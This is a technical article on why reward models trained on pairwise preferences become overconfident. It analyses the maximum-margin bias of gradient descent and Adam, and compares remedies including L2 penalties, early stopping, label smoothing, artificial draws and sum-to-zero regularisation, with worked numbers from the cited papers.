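Suppose A and B have each beaten the other once, and B has beaten C once. The fit gives A and B even chances. It also predicts that A beats C with certainty, although no labeller compared them, because a chain of wins leads from A through B to C and none leads back. If C then beats A once, a chain of wins leads from every response to every other, the fit becomes finite, and the probability that A beats C drops from 1 to 0.40. A probability of 1 from such a fit is very weak evidence, since one more label can reverse the prediction.

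Preference data for reward models often contain two responses per prompt and one label per pair, so Ford's condition fails on every prompt if each response has its own reward. With a shared network, Gordan's condition applies instead, because comparisons from different prompts constrain the same weights. A network with few features can have a finite fit on data where separate rewards would diverge, but adding features can make its weights diverge too.

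### How fast a single gap grows

The simplest case has one comparison and one parameter, the gap z itself, which starts at 0. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, increases z at the rate 1 − σ(z), or 1/(1 + e^z). Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^z and integrating over the training time t gives

z + e^z = 1 + t

At t = 100 the gap z is about 4.57 and the predicted probability is 0.990. At t = 10,000 the gap is 9.21 and the probability is 0.9999. For large t, the gap is close to log t and the loss is close to 1/t, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the gap. Reaching a gap of 20 would take almost 500 million units of time. The shrinking slope therefore keeps the gap moderate in any realistic run of plain gradient descent.

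Adding labels that agree has a similar effect to training for longer. If three labellers all prefer the same response and the loss sums over their labels, the slope is three times as large, so the gap at t = 100 equals the gap that one label would produce at t = 300, which is 5.69. The two extra labels add about log 3, or 1.1, to the gap, whereas training a hundred times longer on a single label would add 4.6. Once the data are separable, the gap can depend more on the length of training than on the amount of evidence.

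### The maximum-margin direction

With many comparisons and many weights, infinitely many directions order the training pairs correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent on a linear model approaches one of them. For a small enough fixed step size and any starting point, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

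where ŵ is the shortest vector of weights that gives every training comparison a gap of at least 1. Equivalently, ŵ points in the direction with the largest margin, meaning the largest value of the smallest gap for weights of a fixed length. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. The direction of w(t) therefore converges to that of ŵ, while its length grows without limit.

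This happens because the logistic loss has an exponential tail. When a gap z is large, the comparison's slope is close to e^(−z), so a comparison with a gap of 10 contributes about 150 times as much to the gradient as one with a gap of 15. Late in training, nearly all the gradient comes from the comparisons with the smallest gaps, and the updates are combinations of their difference vectors. Statisticians call these comparisons support vectors. Losses whose slopes fall more slowly, such as those with polynomial tails, do not in general lead to the same direction.

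Suppose one comparison has the difference vector (1, 0) and another has (0, 2). The smallest weights with both gaps at 1 are 1 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. Gradient flow from zero gives these values:

| Training time | First gap | Second gap | First weight divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.57 | 5.98 | 1.53 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 10.60 | 1.74 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 15.20 | 1.82 |
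| Limit | ∞ | ∞ | 2 |

The difference between the two gaps settles at log 4, or about 1.39, and matters less as both gaps grow. After a million units of time, the ratio of the weights is still 9 per cent short of its limit. Soudry and colleagues show that for almost every data set, the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks this slowly, like 1/log t, while the training loss shrinks like 1/t.

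The maximum-margin direction uses the smallest weights that separate all the training pairs by a given gap, so it gives no weight to a feature that no training comparison requires. It is uncommitted only in this limited sense, which concerns the relative sizes of the weights. The predicted probabilities of the preferred responses still all approach 1 on the training pairs.

As the scale grows, the loss on any held-out pair that the maximum-margin direction orders wrongly grows like log t, where t is the number of gradient descent steps. The same paper reports this pattern in an image-recognition network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, even though the validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003.

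Soudry and colleagues conclude that a rising validation loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and they advise watching the error rate instead. That is reasonable for a classifier, whose answer depends only on the sign of its output. In RLHF the scale of the rewards matters too, so a reward model whose validation loss is rising is getting worse.

### The same process in terms of the comparisons

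Gradient descent on separable data also has a description in terms of the comparisons, and an entropy appears in it. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, track how much each comparison contributes to the gradient. Their account is simplest for the exponential loss, e^(−z), which the logistic loss approaches at large gaps. The share of comparison i is

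q_i = exp(−z_i) / Σ exp(−z_j)

These shares are positive and sum to 1. A gradient step adds a multiple of v = Σ q_i x_i to the weights, so it raises each gap z_i by that multiple of x_i · v. The step therefore multiplies each share by a factor that decreases as x_i · v increases, then rescales the shares to sum to 1.

This multiplicative update is a form of mirror descent, a version of gradient descent that measures the size of a step with something other than ordinary distance, in this case a measure derived from the entropy of the shares. The update reduces half the squared length of v. The derivative of this quantity with respect to q_i is x_i · v, which is why the factors take this form. Ji and Telgarsky prove that the length of v falls towards its smallest possible value, and that this value equals the largest margin attainable with weights of length 1.

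In the example with difference vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2), training from zero starts with equal shares, so v starts at (0.5, 1), with length 1.12. A step of size 0.25 raises the first gap by 0.125 and the second by 0.5. The shares become 0.59 and 0.41, and the length of v falls to 1.01. The length ends at 0.89, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2. This four-to-one ratio produces the difference of log 4 between the gaps.

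The entropy of the shares measures how evenly the gradient is divided among the comparisons, whereas the entropy in the Bradley-Terry duality measures uncertainty about which response a labeller prefers. On separable data, the Bradley-Terry entropy goes to zero. The entropy of the shares starts at its maximum when the weights start at zero and ends positive whenever two or more comparisons keep a share. A reward model can be highly confident about every pair while many pairs still have equal shares of the gradient, so a high entropy of the shares does not prevent overconfidence.

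Ji and Telgarsky also show that convergence to the maximum-margin direction is slow partly because of the step size. With n comparisons and a fixed step size, the error in the direction after t steps shrinks like log n / log t. If the step size grows in inverse proportion to the loss, the error shrinks like (log n)/t. But the weights then grow in proportion to t instead of log t, so the model's confidence also grows faster.

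### What changes with Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides that average by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. This largely cancels the gradient's size, so a parameter whose gradient has a steady sign moves by about the learning rate at each step.

Adam's steps don't shrink as the gradient falls, so the single gap no longer stays near log t. With a learning rate of 0.00001, plain gradient descent needs about a billion steps to bring z from 0 to 9.21, while Adam needs somewhat under a million. (In a real network many parameters move together, and both take far fewer.) Adam's formula also includes a small stability constant in the denominator, typically 10⁻⁸, but in this example the gradient only falls to that size at a gap of about 18. The constant therefore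 has almost no effect over the range of gaps that matters for reward models.

Using Adam also changes the final direction of the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that on a linear model, Adam converges to the direction with the largest ℓ∞ margin, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible when no weight may exceed 1 in size. Gradient descent instead maximises the smallest gap for a fixed ordinary (Euclidean) length of the weights. For some learning-rate schedules, Adam converges to its direction in polynomial time, whereas gradient descent with a fixed step takes exponentially long to reach a given accuracy in direction.

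Reward models trained with gradient descent and Adam can both fit the training data perfectly and still rank a new pair differently. Suppose the only training comparison has the difference vector (2, 1). Starting from zero, gradient descent gives the first feature twice the weight of the second, while Adam gives both the same weight. Now take a new pair with differences of 1 and −1.5. With weights of 2 and 1, the reward gap is 0.5 and the first response ranks higher, but with weights of 1 and 1, the gap is −0.5 and the second response ranks higher.

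The result for Adam assumes that each step uses the whole data set. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies steps that use one example at a time, and constructs data on which this version of Adam converges to the same direction as gradient descent. In general, its direction maximises a margin whose definition depends on the data. Reward models train on batches much larger than one comparison and much smaller than the data set, so neither result directly establishes which direction Adam favours in practice.

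### Deep networks and fine-tuned language models

Most of the theory for deep networks assumes homogeneity. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number α multiplies its output by α^L. A network with three layers of weights, ReLU activations, no bias terms and no skip connections has order 3, so doubling its parameters multiplies every reward gap by 8.

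Once gradient flow on a homogeneous network reaches a low enough loss, the loss goes to zero and the direction of the parameters converges. The limit satisfies the first-order (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker, or KKT) conditions of a margin problem, which is to find the smallest parameters that give every training comparison a gap of at least 1. Vardi stresses that this is much weaker than the linear result. A KKT point need not be even a local optimum of the margin problem. The problem also involves the parameters of the whole network, so a large margin doesn't translate simply into a description of the reward function.

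Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, extend the result to steepest descent, a family of optimisers that each measure the size of the parameters differently. Once the network classifies all its training data correctly, the margin that corresponds to the optimiser starts to increase. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, add momentum and show that Adam without the stability constant tends towards KKT points of the ℓ∞ margin problem. In their experiments, which margin applied also depended on the optimiser.

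*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the homogeneity assumption to cover networks that are close to homogeneous when the parameters are large, including networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. It proves that once training brings the loss below a threshold that depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity, the parameters converge in direction and a normalised margin rises almost steadily.

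A fine-tuned language model violates several of these assumptions. Its normalisation layers and attention softmax break exact homogeneity. Cai and colleagues cover residual connections and nearly homogeneous activations, but their results do not automatically extend to transformers. Gronich and Vardi assume a smooth homogeneous model, so their main results exclude the ordinary ReLU. They also assume that the direction of the parameters converges and that the learning rate decays slowly enough for its sum over time to be infinite. Fine-tuning schedules typically bring the learning rate to zero after a fixed number of steps, so the sum is finite.

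These theorems differ most seriously from practice in the length of training. They all describe the limit of infinite time, when the starting point no longer matters. Developers usually train a reward model for one or a few passes over the data, starting from a language model whose parameters already encode a great deal. Vardi describes certain diagonal linear networks in which a large initialisation leads to a different kind of margin from the one the limit predicts, even when training stops at a loss as small as 10⁻¹⁰. The starting point is therefore likely to matter much more for a reward model trained for one epoch.

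The linear theory applies to the common setup in which a linear reward layer is trained on top of a frozen language model. The features are then fixed, so training departs from the theory only in the choice of optimiser and the finite training time. For a fully fine-tuned model, the theorems support the weaker expectations that gaps on fitted pairs will keep growing while training continues, and that updates will increasingly come from the pairs with the smallest gaps. Both follow from the shape of the logistic loss and assume nothing about the architecture except that it can keep fitting the data.

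### The entropy problem behind an L2 penalty

An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)|w|² to the loss, where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength. The penalised loss always has a finite minimum. It also has its own entropy problem, which follows from the identity for a single comparison. In terms of the probability a of the opposite label, that identity is

log(1 + e^(−z)) = max over a of [H(a) − az]

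Substituting z_i = w · x_i and summing over comparisons turns the penalised loss into

max over a of [Σ H(a_i) − w · Σ a_i x_i + (λ/2)|w|²]

Training minimises this over w. The bracket is concave in the probabilities and convex in the weights, and the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the minimisation and maximisation can change places. For fixed a, the last two terms are smallest at w = Σ a_i x_i / λ, where they equal −|Σ a_i x_i|² / (2λ). So

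lowest penalised loss = max over a of [Σ H(a_i) − |Σ a_i x_i|² / (2λ)]

Without a penalty, the feature constraints require Σ a_i x_i to be exactly zero. With a penalty, the sum can be nonzero, but the objective worsens with the square of its size. On separable data, the exact constraints allow only the trivial solution a = 0, whereas the penalised problem has a useful solution with every a_i strictly between 0 and 1.

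When λ is large, missing the totals costs little, so the entropy term dominates and every prediction approaches 0.5. When λ is small, the cost of a miss dominates. Write each a_i as s q_i, where s is their sum and the shares q_i add up to 1. For small a_i, the part of the objective that depends on the shares is approximately

s × [H(q) − (s/λ) × ½|Σ q_i x_i|²]

where H(q) is the entropy of the shares. As λ goes to zero, s also goes to zero, but s/λ grows without limit because the weights do. The solution therefore makes |Σ q_i x_i| as small as possible, which is the quantity that gradient descent reduces in Ji and Telgarsky's account. A vanishing penalty thus leads to the maximum-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues attribute this result to Rosset and colleagues, who proved it in 2004 without reference to any optimiser.

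For one comparison with x = 1, the minimum satisfies λw = 1 − σ(w). With λ = 1, the gap w is 0.40 and the predicted probability is about 0.60. With λ = 0.01, the gap is 3.36 and the probability is about 0.97. With λ = 100, the probability is 0.501.

The penalised fit also predicts a higher probability when more labellers agree. If ten labellers agree about this pair and λ stays at 1, their labels multiply the unpenalised loss by ten, which has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. The predicted probability is then 0.84, and with a hundred unanimous labels it is 0.97. Without the penalty, the probability approaches 1 in the limit of training, whether there is one label or a hundred. The strength of the penalty's effect depends on λ and on the scale of the features.

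### Stopping early

Stopping gradient descent before it converges has a similar effect to a penalty. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compare the weight vector after t steps of size η with the one that minimises the penalised loss at λ = 1/(ηt). Both use the average loss over the data, and gradient descent starts from zero. For any smooth convex loss and small enough steps, the angle between the two vectors is at most 45 degrees, and the early-stopped vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised one.

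In the case of a single gap, gradient flow for a time t corresponds to λ = 1/t:

| Training time t | Gap when stopped | Probability | Matching λ | Gap with penalty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.966 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 7.23 | 0.9993 |

The two gaps stay within a factor of 1.4 of each other, but at t = 100 the stopped model gives the opposite label a probability of 1 per cent, while the penalised model gives it 3.4 per cent. The correspondence is close enough to explain why stopping early limits confidence, but the entropy result doesn't carry over exactly, because an early-stopped model only stays near a solution to the penalised entropy problem.

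On separable data, the two sets of weights can move closer together or further apart over time. Wu and colleagues prove that if the support vectors span the same space as all the data, λ can be chosen at each time so that the distance between them goes to zero. They also construct a data set of two examples on which the distance grows without limit for every choice of λ, though very slowly, at a rate of log log |w|.

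Their main results concern noisy labels. They assume that the features are Gaussian and that the true label probabilities have the logistic form. With at least as many features as examples, the training data are almost surely separable, even though the labels are partly random. If gradient descent stops at the right time, its predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. If it runs to convergence, the expected loss on new data is infinite and the squared error of its probabilities stays above a positive constant.

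The argument for early stopping rests on an inequality. For any comparison weights u,

|w_t − u|² / (2ηt) + loss(w_t) ≤ loss(u) + |u|² / (2ηt)

Suppose training stops at the first step where the training loss is no higher than that of the true weights u. At the step before, the loss was still at least that of u, so by the inequality, the distance from w to u is no more than the length of u. The weights are therefore at most twice as long as the true ones, and training up to that point cannot have inflated the gaps very far.

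This stopping rule requires knowing the true weights, so the theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it. In practice, finding one depends on validation data and training choices. The theorem also assumes that features are fixed and that true preferences follow a logistic model. Fine-tuning a network changes its features, and human preferences may not follow a logistic model.

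Early stopping can improve accuracy too. Wu and colleagues prove that, for one class of problems with sparse true weights, every method that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. In a simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, both the loss and the error rate on new data rose once gradient descent began to fit the training labels perfectly.

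This seems to conflict with the image-recognition experiment, where the error kept falling for thousands of epochs after the validation loss began to rise. Label noise plausibly explains the difference. The labels in CIFAR-10 are mostly correct, so fitting every one of them does little harm. Preference labels are much noisier, as the disagreements among InstructGPT's labellers suggest, and a model that fits all of them fits many that depended on who happened to do the labelling. The analysis with noisy labels therefore applies better to reward models, even though it uses a simpler network.

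### Comparisons built from the best of N responses

Separation in these examples comes from having too few labels, but best-of-N sampling, a common way of building preference data, produces it at any sample size. A developer draws N responses to a prompt, and a judge picks the best as the preferred response. The rejected response is either a random choice from the others (best-versus-random) or the worst of the set (best-versus-worst).

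Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse this procedure for a judge who always follows a fixed underlying reward, with no ties. The preferred response always has the higher underlying reward, so no pair appears with its labels reversed, even in an infinite data set. Minimising the logistic loss therefore keeps pushing the preferred response's learned reward further above the other's. If the class of rewards is unbounded, the loss has no finite minimiser, and the paper describes the training objective as pairwise margin maximisation.

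The phrase has a different meaning here than in Soudry and colleagues' theorem, which shows that gradient descent approaches the direction that makes the smallest gap as large as possible. The result for best-of-N data describes the loss, not the direction an optimiser takes. The loss falls as any correctly ordered gap widens, and it weights each gap by how often that pair appears.

Suppose the developer uses a slightly different procedure, taking the best of N responses as the preferred one but drawing the rejected one independently from the same language model. The gaps then stay finite because the rejected response is sometimes the better of the two, so both orders occur. By the rule for independent sources described earlier, the correct reward is the log of the ratio between a response's probability of being the best of N and its probability under the language model. This reward ranks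 all responses in the same order as the underlying reward.

Its gaps depend heavily on N. If the language model produces ten responses with equal probability, the gap between the best and the fifth from the bottom is 0.75 for N = 2, 2.23 for N = 4 and 10.9 for N = 16. These gaps give the best one a 0.68, 0.90 and 0.99998 probability of winning, although the responses and the judge's opinion of them are the same in all three cases. In general the gap grows in proportion to N, and it grows faster when a larger share of the language model's responses fall between the two in quality. A large reward gap can therefore result from how a developer assembled the pairs rather than from a stronger preference.

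For the two practical procedures, Pukdee and colleagues show that if the class of rewards is convex and bounded, the best reward in it approaches the corresponding independent-sampling target as N grows. The error shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) for best-versus-random pairs and exponentially for best-versus-worst pairs. Both procedures therefore have a target that orders responses sensibly, but the bound on the rewards keeps the gaps between them finite. Without a bound, a developer relies on the optimiser stopping before the gaps grow too large.

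A larger N also narrows the range of pairs in the data, because the preferred responses cluster near the top. In simulations with independently drawn rejected responses, a large N gave higher accuracy on small data sets, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. In the same paper's experiments on real prompts, which used a linear reward layer on a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on 2,048 best-versus-random comparisons with N = 16 was as accurate as training on 8,192 with N = 2, but required twice as many generated responses. These experiments measured only how often the reward model ordered pairs correctly. A developer who chose N = 16 to need fewer labels would also be choosing data that require much larger reward gaps.

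## Which training choices keep a reward model from becoming overconfident?

The gap between the rewards for two responses stays moderate if developers stop training after about one pass over the comparisons, soften the labels, or penalise large rewards. Some of these choices let the gap grow as more labellers agree, while others fix its size in advance. The published experiments mostly measure whether a reward model ranks responses correctly, which is a weak test of its confidence.

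### How to measure overconfidence

A reward model is calibrated if the responses it favours with probability 0.8 win 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, an evaluator groups the predictions into bins by predicted probability, finds the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

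Suppose a reward model orders 75 per cent of held-out pairs correctly and every reward gap has size 3. It predicts 0.95 each time, so its calibration error is 0.20. Its average logistic loss is 0.80, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that always predicts 0.5. Dividing the rewards by 2.7 reduces the gaps to log 3 and the loss to 0.56 without changing the accuracy.

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing a model's scores by a constant, the temperature, which a developer fits on held-out data. *Safety-Flag* (2026) applies it to language models used as content moderators. The best temperatures for the general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all of these models were substantially overconfident. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), citing earlier work on classifiers, notes that temperature scaling often calibrates better than label smoothing, which changes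 the training labels. Because rescaling the rewards is equivalent to changing the KL coefficient β, a developer who tunes β may correct an inflated reward scale without measuring it.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. This benchmark has four responses to each prompt, one of them correct. The researchers converted the four rewards into the probability that each response was the best, and compared these probabilities with the correct answers. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, where a small error can make a response entirely wrong.

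A low calibration error on this benchmark doesn't show that the reward gaps match human disagreement. A model that gave each of the four responses a probability of 0.25 would have no calibration error, even though it couldn't identify the correct one. Because each prompt has one fixed answer, a model that always found it would be best calibrated with infinite reward gaps. The formula in the paper's appendix also divides each reward by the sum of the four rewards, but Bradley-Terry rewards must be exponentiated first. If the code did the same, the reported errors would not reflect the calibration of the models' actual predictions.

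Evaluators who use comparisons should also bin predictions by the probability of the response that the model rates as more likely to be preferred, and count how often that response matches the label. If they always use the probability of the response labelled as preferred, the observed frequency is 1 in every bin, and the most confident model gets the best score. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which studies control tasks, the preferred item always comes second, so the calibration plots cover only half of the probability range. Of the five methods the paper compares, the two with the lowest calibration error were Bayesian, meaning that they keep a distribution over parameters instead of a single estimate.

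Some papers use "calibration" for other properties. *InfAlign* (2024) compares the reward of each response with its rank among 100 responses to the same prompt. It finds a mismatch on most of ten prompts for a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. *CHARM* (2025) adjusts rewards to remove a reward model's bias towards particular language models, using scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Neither result shows whether a predicted probability of 0.9 is right nine times in ten.

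### Why developers stop after about one epoch

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) describe one epoch, or one pass over the training data, as the general limit for reward models in RLHF. They cite the InstructGPT paper for the observation that a reward model's loss on test data can rise after the first epoch.

In the first epoch, every label is new. If the comparisons are independent draws, each gradient step therefore lowers, on average, the expected loss on unseen comparisons. If labellers disagree about a pair, some fresh labels favour the less popular response and narrow the gap between the two responses' rewards. But if the data set contains only one label for the pair, every later epoch repeats that label and widens the gap further.

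The gaps between rewards can grow large even in one epoch. Nine responses to one prompt produce 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight, so a model can start to memorise individual responses in a single pass. The learning rate also matters, because a few large steps can widen a gap as much as many small ones. The number of epochs is therefore only a rough guide to how far training has moved the rewards.

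Zhu and colleagues attribute the rising test loss to pairs with very few labels. In their example, response A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have true rewards of 0. Labellers compare A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. A wins that single comparison with probability 0.73 and C wins with probability 0.27, and the fit places the winner infinitely far above the loser. If C wins, a policy trained on the fitted rewards without a KL penalty would always choose C.

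The paper turns this example into a theorem. For any fixed number of comparisons above 500, there is a problem with three responses in which the fitted rewards can have an arbitrarily large expected loss, with probability at least 0.09. In the construction, the rare pair appears exactly once with probability about 0.37, and the worse response wins that comparison with probability 0.27, so both happen with probability about 0.10. The fitted rewards converge to the true ones with unlimited data and fixed comparison frequencies, but reward models are rarely trained in conditions close to these, since most of their pairs have only one label.

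### Label smoothing, repeated labels and artificial draws

Label smoothing replaces the label 1 with 1 − e, where e is an assumed error rate. The loss for a comparison with reward gap z becomes

(1 − e) log(1 + exp(−z)) + e log(1 + exp(z))

The loss is lowest where σ(z) = 1 − e, which means the gap z is log((1 − e)/e). This is about 2.2 for e = 0.1, 2.9 for e = 0.05 and 4.6 for e = 0.01. Beyond that point the loss rises, so training shrinks the gap.

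Smoothing also restores the maximum-entropy result for separable data. Each comparison counts as 1 − e of a win for the preferred response and e of a win for the other, so every compared pair has some wins in both directions and the fit is finite. The fitted predictions have the highest entropy among those that match these altered win totals. The limit of 2.2 applies only to pairs that labellers compared, because gaps still add along a chain. If A scores 2.2 above B and B scores 2.2 above C, the gap between A and C is 4.4, which gives a predicted probability of 0.988 that A is preferred to C.

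The method lowers confidence even where the labels already show disagreement. If labellers split three to one and e is 0.1, the target falls from 0.75 to 0.70, and the best reward gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85. This is a correction only if the labels understate how much people disagree.

A developer could instead build the error rate into the prediction by assuming that labellers with a clear preference accidentally choose the wrong response with probability e. The predicted chance of the observed label is then (1 − e)σ(z) + eσ(−z). With unanimous labels, this chance keeps rising towards 1 − e as the gap z grows, so no finite gap maximises it. Assuming that a tenth of the labels are wrong therefore limits the gap only if the assumption is built into the training target.

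Collecting several labels for the same pair limits the reward gap by providing evidence of disagreement. For a pair on which 75 per cent of people prefer A, three independent labellers are unanimous 44 per cent of the time, five 24 per cent and ten 6 per cent. A split sets a finite gap for that pair, but the gaps for other pairs can still grow without limit. With three labels per pair, the same budget covers a third as many pairs. Thies and colleagues cite a related approach by Halpern and colleagues, who train an ensemble of reward functions so that its combined predictions match how annotators divided.

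An easier way to limit overconfidence is to add artificial draws, each of which counts as half a win for each response. With n unanimous labels and one artificial draw, the best-fitting reward gap between the two responses is log((n + 0.5)/0.5), which is finite and grows with n. An L2 penalty has a similar effect. Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) add an L2 penalty in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* because they compare each set of responses along a tree. A tree has no cycles, so some ordering always agrees with every comparison, and the fit diverges without a penalty.

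The best gap for a pair with unanimous labels depends on the method as follows:

| Method | 1 label | 10 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss alone | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Label smoothing, e = 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| One artificial draw | 1.10 | 3.04 | 5.30 |
| L2 penalty on the gap, λ = 1 | 0.40 | 1.63 | 3.36 |

Label smoothing treats one label the same as a hundred unanimous labels. Artificial draws, like the L2 penalty, let the reward gap grow with the evidence, which keeps the model's confidence closer to what the comparisons support. When nearly every pair has only one label, however, this difference has little effect on individual pairs, and the amount of evidence depends mainly on how many similar pairs the network has seen.

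### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues propose changing the labels during training. In each epoch, the model first learns from the current labels, and then each label moves part of the way towards the model's prediction. A label of 1 might become 0.95 and then 0.91, so it pushes the reward gap up less and less. Training settles when labels and predictions agree. The paper presents this as a form of pessimism, because the model learns from pairs with many comparisons and largely ignores pairs with few.

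In the simplest case, iterative data smoothing is equivalent to an L2 penalty. Suppose each response has its own reward, starting at zero. A training step changes a reward by α times the difference between the response's wins under the current labels and its expected wins. The label update then changes those wins by −β times the same difference, where β is here the fraction by which labels move rather than the KL coefficient. If both updates use the same predictions, the reward plus α/β times the wins under the current labels never changes. At the end, the labels match the predictions, so

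(β/α) × reward = original wins − expected wins

A fixed point of iterative data smoothing satisfies exactly the condition for a minimum of the logistic loss with an L2 penalty of strength β/α. Both methods therefore solve the same entropy problem, in which predictions may differ from the win totals but are penalised for the difference. The equivalence fails when the whole network is trained, because its features change along with the rewards.

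In the example with A, B and C, the ratio β/α determines which one ranks first. Suppose A beats B 731 times in 1,000 and C wins its only comparison with A. If β/α is 2, the final rewards are 0.37 for A, −0.63 for B and 0.26 for C, so A correctly ranks first. If β/α is 0.1, the gaps between rewards are still finite, but the rewards are −0.25, −1.25 and 1.49, and C ranks first because of one misleading label. Zhu and colleagues report better results than standard training both in problems like this one and with neural networks.

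### Margin terms

Some developers change the loss to favour a larger reward gap z, commonly by subtracting a margin m from it, so the loss becomes log(1 + exp(−(z − m))). With unanimous labels, the gap that minimises the loss is still infinite, but training widens the gap faster. When labellers split three to one, a margin of 1 raises the loss-minimising gap from 1.10 to 1.78. The predicted probability then rises from 0.75, which matches the labels, to 0.86, which is overconfident.

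*Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues for margins that vary from pair to pair, because the ordinary loss treats slight and strong preferences alike. Varying the margins can add information if they come from labellers' ratings of how much better one response is. But the strength of a preference is different from the share of people who hold it. If everyone slightly prefers the same response, the Bradley-Terry model still calls for a large gap between the two responses' rewards.

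The hinge loss, max(0, m − z), also contains a margin, but training stops widening the gap z once it reaches m, because the loss is then zero. The expected loss is lowest at a gap of m whether 55 or 95 per cent of labellers prefer the response. The hinge loss therefore limits the size of the rewards but discards information about how divided the labellers were, which a calibrated model needs.

### Hidden-state norms and the sum-to-zero penalty

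Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, studied where in the network rewards grow. The last layer computes the reward from the hidden state, the list of activations that represents the prompt and response. The reward equals the norm (length) of that layer's weight vector, times the norm of the hidden state, times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so reward gaps can grow through any of these factors.

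The norm of the last layer's weights stayed close to its starting value of 1. In two models with three billion parameters, the distance between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses grew steadily during training, as did its variance, and a few pairs had very large distances. Hong and colleagues conclude that this spread in hidden-state norms is the main reason reward models overfit.

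The researchers trained models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families on 51,200 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a data set of responses from 17 language models. The labels came from ArmoRM, another reward model. They then tested whether the models ranked responses the same way as ArmoRM, including on new prompts and on responses from four language models that were not used to produce the training data.

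Two other losses were tested alongside the logistic and hinge losses. The normalised loss divides the gap between the rewards r(A) and r(B) by √(r(A)² + r(B)²). This ratio cannot exceed √2, so the probability inside the loss cannot exceed about 0.80, although the rewards can have any scale. The boosted loss adds terms that push the preferred reward above zero and the other below it. When preferences split three to one, this raises the gap that minimises the loss from 1.10 under the logistic loss to about 1.5.

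Their own method, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, penalises the square of the average reward over all the responses in a training batch. The table gives Kendall's τ (the share of pairs in the correct order minus the share in the wrong order) when both the prompts and the language models that wrote the responses were new.

| Reward model | Logistic | Hinge | Normalised | Boosted | Sum-to-zero |
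|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.507 | 0.513 | 0.449 | 0.494 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.556 | 0.451 | 0.520 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.551 | 0.585 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.587 | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.611 |

The sum-to-zero penalty gave the best results, and the boosted loss was worse than the logistic loss in every model. This fits the idea that larger gaps harm generalisation. But the hinge loss, which limits gaps directly, helped only the Llama models, and only slightly. The penalty's largest gain, 0.024 for Qwen2.5 3B, means the model ordered about 1.2 per cent more pairs correctly. On new pairs from the training prompts, no model gained more than half a percentage point in accuracy.

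The reason for the gain is uncertain, because the penalty as printed doesn't limit reward gaps. If every preferred response had a reward of 100 and every rejected one −100, the average reward and the penalty would both be zero. The penalty limits the average reward and, because batches vary, the differences in average reward between prompts, neither of which the Bradley-Terry loss constrains. The gradient printed in the paper doesn't match this penalty. It is proportional to each response's own reward, which would follow from penalising the average squared reward.

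A penalty on squared rewards would make the best reward gap finite, but still large. At the strength Hong and colleagues used in these tests (0.001), the best gap for a unanimous pair would be about 5.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.997. At 0.01, it would be 3.9, or a probability of 0.98. Both are far above the limit from label smoothing with e = 0.1. The paper reports that, with the penalty, hidden-state norms varied less and stayed in a similar range on all the test sets. So the penalty may help by keeping rewards comparable across prompts, even if it does little to make predictions less certain.

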